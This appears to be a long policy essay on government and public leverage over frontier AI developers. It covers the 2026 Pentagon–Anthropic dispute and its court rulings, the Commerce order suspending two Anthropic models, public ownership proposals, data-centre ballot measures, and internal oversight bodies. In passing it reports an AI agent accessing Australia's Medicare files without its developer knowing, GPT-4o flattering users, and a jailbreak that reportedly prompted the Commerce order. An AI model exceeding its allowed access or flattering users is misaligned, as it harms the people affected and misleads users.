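The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous AI model, subject to deadlines and a hearing. Even without that law, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in one evening in June 2026. Governments without an AI regulator still have other powers over AI companies.

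A government can stop buying from a company and press its contractors to do the same. It can also use export controls, which restrict what technology foreigners may receive. Emergency laws give it stronger powers. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put national defence orders first. Officials can also threaten a company privately, which takes little effort if the company believes the threat. The state can also acquire some or all of the company's shares. Legislators wrote most of these laws to deal with spies, weapons or wartime shortages, not AI safety.

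### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

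*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

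At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

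Hegseth relied partly on a 2010 law meant to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from those systems, but only after consulting procurement officials and finding in writing that no milder measure would be enough. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after the announcement. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and did not discuss milder measures. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

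Other agencies obeyed the president quickly. The day after his social media post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused a request to authorise a Claude model and said its use was "strictly prohibited." This is weak evidence about the NRC's independence on safety, because choosing office software is very different from deciding whether to shut a reactor. Still, the NRC followed the post four months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, even though a president could not ordinarily dictate its decisions.

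### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had not let the company respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to make contractors boycott Anthropic.

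The government first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. It dropped this argument because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. It then argued that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. This worry has some basis, since the military tests each new version but tests can miss things. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

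Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this law at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so, but in April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war.

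In September the appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the contract allowed. Joel Thayer had made a similar case against Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argued that a military planner faces real uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

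The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is strong because a saboteur hides what he is doing, while Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. If openly stated limits are enough to justify the designation, the Pentagon could exclude many suppliers on the same grounds.

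For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

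### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

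Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying with the department's order, presumably because it could not check each customer's nationality that evening. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the department had not ordered a general shutdown.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Earlier export controls on AI had mostly covered chips and computing equipment. The likely reason for the order emerged in the press. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, cites reports that Amazon had shown the administration evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the White House worried about Chinese access. According to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and claimed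 that other public models could already produce similar results. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the letter gave no details.

The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA, whose report does not give the terms on which it ended.

Going to court would probably not have helped much. Commerce normally issues export controls under a 2018 law that exempts them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, although companies can still raise constitutional claims. Even in the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited 17 days after suing for its first court order. An equally fast lawsuit in June would have restored the models only a few days sooner.

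| | Pentagon's exclusion | Commerce's June order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two laws on supply-chain risk | National security export controls |
| Who decided | The president and the Defense Secretary | The Commerce Department |
| Reasons given | Social media posts and a four-page memo | National security, without details |
| Review by courts | Two federal courts | Probably limited |
| Result | Government-wide ban blocked, Pentagon exclusion upheld, rehearing request pending | Models off for nearly three weeks |

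### Whether intervention was expensive

Sappington and Stiglitz expected intervening in a private firm to be difficult, as it was with Chrysler. In 2026 the US government began two such interventions, one with two social media posts and the other with a letter.

Anthropic's military policy was much harder to change. Nine months after the ultimatum, the company still refused to drop its two limits, and the government had spent most of that time in court. In June, by contrast, the government got what it wanted within hours. Anthropic was privately owned in both cases, so ownership cannot explain the difference. The outcomes differed partly because Anthropic could decline a contract but could not lawfully ignore an export control. It also cared far more about its military limits than about keeping two models on sale for another three weeks.

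The theory therefore needs qualifying, because private ownership makes intervention difficult only if the law requires the government to explain itself and persuade someone else. National security laws often don't require this, and they can make giving orders to a private firm almost as easy as telephoning a nationalised one. In the earlier example of the power company, the minister could give the wasteful coal order because intervening was easy.

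Anthropic and its customers bore most of the harm. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm after the February announcements, and some contractors began looking for other suppliers. An official who bears little of this harm has little reason to make sure that an order's benefits outweigh it.

The February orders were at least public, because everyone could read Trump's and Hegseth's posts, whereas voters rarely found out when British ministers pressed the boards of nationalised industries. Anthropic, which had other customers and could sue, was also in a stronger position than a British chairman who needed the minister to approve his next power station.

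Hegseth's private ultimatum was closer to the British practice. The public knows the details because Anthropic refused and went to court. A company that gave in to a similar threat might have kept quiet, so the known disputes probably understate how often informal pressure works.

### Soft nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has speculated that the US government will eventually take over the leading AI projects. Some AI policy researchers think the government is more likely to gain control piece by piece, through contracts, export rules, security clearances, limits on customers and small shareholdings. They call this soft nationalization.

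Some argue that the US government is unlikely to take ownership of AI developers. The companies are worth enormous sums, and at firms such as Google, AI development is closely tied to the rest of the business. American politicians also generally prefer private competition. A government that mainly wants to keep AI from China or use it in weapons doesn't need to own consumer products such as chatbots. It can take only the powers that address its current concern and add others later.

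The opposing argument is that AI is not an ordinary industry. A government that seriously feared losing control of superhuman AI might override the legal and financial obstacles, as governments have done in wars.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation in this piecemeal sense has already begun. The events of 2026 fit the forecast fairly well, since the government used two unrelated powers against one developer within four months. But the idea is so broad that almost any government action would fit it. The two interventions also had different aims, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude's use, while Commerce wanted to limit who could use Anthropic's models. Lin's ruling then undid part of what the government had gained. This looks more like several officials using whatever powers were available than steady progress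 toward state control.

### The case for building AI publicly

A government could also pay for its own AI instead of trying to control somebody else's. In 2025, for example, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training methods are public.

Supporters of public AI argue that a public developer could serve schools and hospitals that are unprofitable to serve, and could study safety questions that bring in no revenue. It would also employ engineers who understand the technology and do not depend on the industry for their income. Japan's nuclear regulators and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few such engineers.

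A further argument applies to weapons, which a private owner could withhold in an emergency, as in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's nuclear example. Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. That worry would be reasonable if the army came to depend on one company's model, though nothing in Lin's account shows Anthropic trying to stop an operation.

The main difficulty with public ownership is cost. A public developer with a small fraction of what Anthropic has committed to spend could build useful models, but it would give the government no say over the most capable ones, which private companies would still own. A public developer would also need outside oversight, since Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators were more lenient with public power plants and hospitals than with private ones.

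### A share of the profits is not a share of the votes

Several proposals in 2026 would give the public a stake in existing AI companies. Kalash notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer it has supported with public money. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed putting 50% of the shares of leading AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

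Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and pays its shareholders $20 billion a year. A 5% public stake would bring in $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each American, and a 50% stake would bring in about $29 each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pay such dividends out of current profits, since both reported operating losses in their latest quarter.

These sums say nothing about who would run the company, because votes and profits need not go together.

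| Public stake | Share of profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in non-voting shares | 5% | None |
| 50% of ordinary shares, where founders hold special voting shares | About 50% | Possibly a minority of votes |
| One "golden share" | Almost none | A veto over certain decisions |
| Full ownership | All | Full |

The second row resembles Anthropic, where the founders could outvote even Sanders's fund unless the law also changed the company's voting rules. A golden share, by contrast, gives a government power over a company but not much money. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker.

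Todd Tucker, who writes on economic policy, considers democratic control a more important reason for public shareholdings than money. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, doubts that shareholdings would provide such control, since having a few officials make technical decisions out of sight is not very democratic either. It favours detailed regulation of private companies. The British experience supports this doubt, because ministers fully controlled the nationalised industries and consumers still had little say.

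### Objections to public ownership

A state that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. If a safety order cut the value of the trillion-dollar developer by 10%, a fund with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. The minister responsible would have a reason to hesitate, and so would voters who expected a yearly payment from the fund. Kalash thinks companies might offer a small stake as "political insurance" against tougher rules.

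He proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, with few or no votes and no link to the departments that regulate AI or buy it. The company would get no exemption from safety rules or competition law, and no promise of a bailout. These conditions are sensible but would be hard to guarantee in the United States. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the heads of a safety regulator, and perhaps the fund's managers, for refusing to break the rules.

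Public ownership could also drive away a company's foreign customers. According to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, Europeans who already worry about their privacy, or about Washington cutting them off from ChatGPT, would probably worry more if the US government owned shares in OpenAI. They already have reason to worry, since in its June order Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models without owning any of the company. Owning non-voting shares would add little to that power but might still make customers more suspicious.

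The most serious objection is that a government that can easily stop a dangerous use of AI can just as easily order one. The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic over mass surveillance because the company was free to refuse. If the state had owned Anthropic outright, the same officials could have replaced its managers, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

Private ownership offers only partial protection against this, because the government can buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

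## What influence citizens have over frontier AI developers

Government orders and public shareholdings give citizens influence over AI developers only as far as citizens can influence the government. Americans had that chance on 3 November 2026, when they elected a new Congress and many state governors. In ten states, some also voted directly on data centres, where developers train and run their models.

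### What the exit poll measured

NBC News asked voters in its exit poll how much AI and data centres had counted in their choice for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% called the subject "crucial" and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Politicians could take the combined 56% as a clear instruction.

But voters could call any number of subjects a major factor. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten said this about government corruption, and about as many said it about the cost of living. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

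The exit poll question also combined two subjects, so someone afraid of losing control of AI and someone annoyed by an electricity bill could both answer "crucial". Local worries seem to have been more common. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry.

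It is unclear how many votes the issue changed. In the same survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. Yet Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests Republicans had turned against data centres too, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out.

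If so, voters had some influence before the election. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that David Crowley, now governor-elect of Wisconsin, first opposed a moratorium, a temporary ban on building data centres, but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced that the state would stop issuing new permits, although the campaign group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott still lost the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded political groups favouring AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

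### Voting on data centres

The local ballots gave voters a more direct say. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. In the other, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected mandatory public hearings for large industrial projects.

The measures varied widely in strength. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure bans any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that this ban lasts ten years and that only another public vote can lift it. Some weaker measures last 180 days, and a few only advise local officials, according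 to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

These votes are good evidence of citizens' influence, because the public and the industry wanted opposite things and the public won. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. It also cites an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

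However, a town can refuse a data centre without stopping the developer from building one elsewhere. Suppose a developer needs one site and has 20 suitable towns to choose from, each with a 90% chance of refusing. If the towns decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is only about 12%. State law also protects many projects that already have approval, and these may become more valuable because the new limits will leave them with fewer competitors.

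Governors appoint the regulators who oversee electricity prices and grid connections, so they can affect projects throughout their state, and a whole state is harder for developers to avoid than a single locality. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) calculates that five states where Democrats won the governorship from Republicans hold 37% of planned American data centre capacity. Texas alone has 22.8%, and its next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. She doesn't take office until January, so it is too early to tell whether she will keep her promise.

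Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds data centres and asked politicians for clear rules, though it may have been planning this for months. The commitments concern its data centres, which voters can influence much more easily than its models.

None of the 41 measures dealt with how a company trains or tests a model. Limiting data centres could slow training by making computing power scarcer, but the developer would still decide how to use what it had and might cut safety research first. A vote on land use also could not have required OpenAI to monitor the agent that opened Australia's Medicare files.

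Congress could do that by passing bills already before it or new ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat. So did William Lawrence, who called for a pause in AI development. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups also want committees to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They add that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

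So far, legislation on electricity costs has advanced faster than legislation on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

### The guardians inside the firms

Some developers have created bodies to put the public interest ahead of profit. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and the board was replaced. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, treats this as a warning that even a formal power to overrule the chief executive may not be enough.

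In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because they make sure charities use their assets for charitable purposes. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and objections from civic groups, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

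The attorneys general allowed a revised plan that October, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

This may be the clearest case so far of public officials changing a frontier developer's decision about who controls it. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so citizens there had some indirect influence. But the officials had this leverage only because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and people in the other 48 states could not vote for either of them.

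Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Under the rules it described in 2023, the trustees elect their successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Citizens' part |
|---|---|---|---|
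| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its existing members | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and stop a release through its safety committee | Indirect, through two elected attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing members | Elect four of seven directors | None |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, under its 2024 rules | The chief executive, after consulting the board | Recommend safety measures | None |

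When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. This overlap makes it hard for the foundation to act as a check on the company.

Caputo is more concerned with the staff who inform the directors. In 2024 a team at OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a problem to the company's leadership and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no formal protection from dismissal. The board therefore relied for information on people the chief executive could replace.

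Caputo would give these teams some of the protections of an independent agency such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The board would have to approve appointments, and the chief executive could not freely dismiss team members. A separate fund would pay for their work, so they could object to a profitable release without endangering their jobs.

Companies may now find it easier than Congress to offer such protection. *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can shield officials from the president, but it doesn't stop a company from shielding its own employees. However, a company can usually rewrite rules it has made for itself. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board. Facebook set up the board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post,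 and eventually put more than $200 million into it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow a company down and that the company would still need outside regulation. Such teams might make a company much safer, but voters would have no more control over them than the chief executive would.

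### Asking the public how a model should behave

In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked members of the public to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses when it trains a model how to behave. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

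Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, which shared about half its ideas with the company's own constitution. It then trained a small model on each. Anthropic reported that the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

The experiment showed that a company could train a model on principles from the public, but it changed Anthropic's products only slightly. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, written mostly by its own staff.

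In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank alternative answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. Participants therefore had some influence, but only where OpenAI was willing to make changes.

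In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) sort public involvement in AI into four tiers. They put consultation led by a company in the second-lowest tier, just above optional customer surveys, because the company keeps control of the decisions. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no real power. That label would be too harsh for these two exercises, since each changed something. But participants in both were asked how a model should answer, not whether the company should build a more powerful one or how long it should test it.

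Citizens can have more effect when they take part in a government-organised discussion. In 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) to sell false investments. The digital ministry recruited citizens through a text-message lottery, and a representative group of 447 discussed online what platforms should have to do. Stanger reports that nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government passed legislation making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and requiring them to disclose deepfakes.

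Many participants at first wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the drawbacks. An ordinary opinion poll would have recorded only the initial level of support. The American exit polls have this weakness because they gave voters no new facts or time for discussion before recording their answers.

The 447 citizens in Taiwan gave their conclusions to a government that could bind the companies, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were free to ignore what people told them. But Taiwan's law dealt with online platforms rather than frontier developers, and Taiwan might have passed a similar law without the citizens.

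### Leaving for another developer

Customers can also influence a developer by complaining or switching to a competitor. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. The reversal probably did not make anyone safer, because GPT-4o was known for flattering its users.

A boycott over safety would have to be very large to do a frontier developer much financial damage. If a million people each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, the developer would lose $240 million a year, about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A few big business customers could do far more damage by leaving, as Anthropic feared when the Pentagon told its contractors to drop the company.

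Leaving is also inconvenient. A chatbot becomes more useful to a person through months of conversations and corrections, and Stanger objects that they can't move this history to a rival. She wants people to be able to do so, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. That would make leaving easier, but customers would still need a rival that behaved better and a way to know that it did. OpenAI's customers could not have left over the Medicare breach in July, because even OpenAI didn't know about it until August.

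### People without a vote or an account

Many people whom AI could harm are not customers of its developers. Those who live near a data centre can at least see it and organise against it. Capital B traces much of the current opposition to data centres back to Memphis, Tennessee, where groups led by Black residents challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight. But if an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the patients could be in any city or country, and a local vote on a data centre would not have helped them.

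People outside the United States can't vote for the American politicians who might regulate frontier AI developers. Their influence depends on how much pressure their own governments can apply, which depends largely on the size of their market. Suppose a developer with revenue of $68 billion a year faces a foreign safety rule that would cost it $200 million a year to follow. A country that provides 0.1% of its revenue, or $68 million, would probably lose the service if it insisted on the rule, while a country that provides 5%, or $3.4 billion, could get the developer to comply. Thirty of the smaller countries could also get it to comply if they adopted the same rule, because together they would provide about $2 billion and the developer would have to make the changes only once.

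The European Union does something like this for its 27 members. Australia acted alone and influenced how OpenAI treats it, getting an apology and faster notice of the next breach. But this influence came after the Medicare breach, and a poorer country with fewer customers might have got less.

American voters could also affect people abroad without meaning to. If enough towns and states refuse data centres, developers may build more in other countries, although The Conversation reports that Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that do. People living near the new sites might influence the buildings, but they would have no more say over the models than people in Ohio have.

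### Public seats on an oversight body

Nguyen and colleagues would give some of these people a formal role in the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed, by reserving seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments. They think the public would not trust a body that tested only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examined the effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry pays for. Countries that are not American allies would still have no reserved seats.

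Public members' influence on a board depends on their number. On a board of nine, two public members who vote together can change the result only when the other seven split four to three, whereas five could win every vote on which they agreed.

It also matters who chooses the members. A company or a president could pick people who were unlikely to object. Campaign groups could nominate members, but they might care most about their own causes. A lottery like Taiwan's would select more typical citizens, who would need pay, staff and time to learn the subject. They might then start to think like the engineers they were supposed to question, a risk Heims and Lodge warn about with customer panels.

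One objection to putting ordinary citizens on a board that makes decisions about AI safety is that those decisions need secrecy and scarce expertise. Each additional person who sees a dangerous test result makes a leak more likely, and a schoolteacher on the board could not judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons was any good.

However, as with reactor safety, only part of the decision is technical. Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing a model now, instead of testing it for another three months, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Suppose the delay would cost the company and its users $100 million. That is $10 million for each expected death prevented. Experts should check these estimates, but the teacher is as well placed as the experts to judge whether that price is worth paying.

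Most of this doesn't require public members to see dangerous information. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing the ratings, restricting detailed findings to the body and the developer, and classifying only the details of dangerous capabilities. Public members could work from the ratings and estimates, and one or two with security clearance could check that the summaries are fair.

The American government currently discloses much less. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. Stanger reports that the process for deciding which models qualify is classified. Officials showed the detailed rules to a handful of companies in August and do not plan to publish them, so citizens cannot check whether the scheme has ever changed a release.
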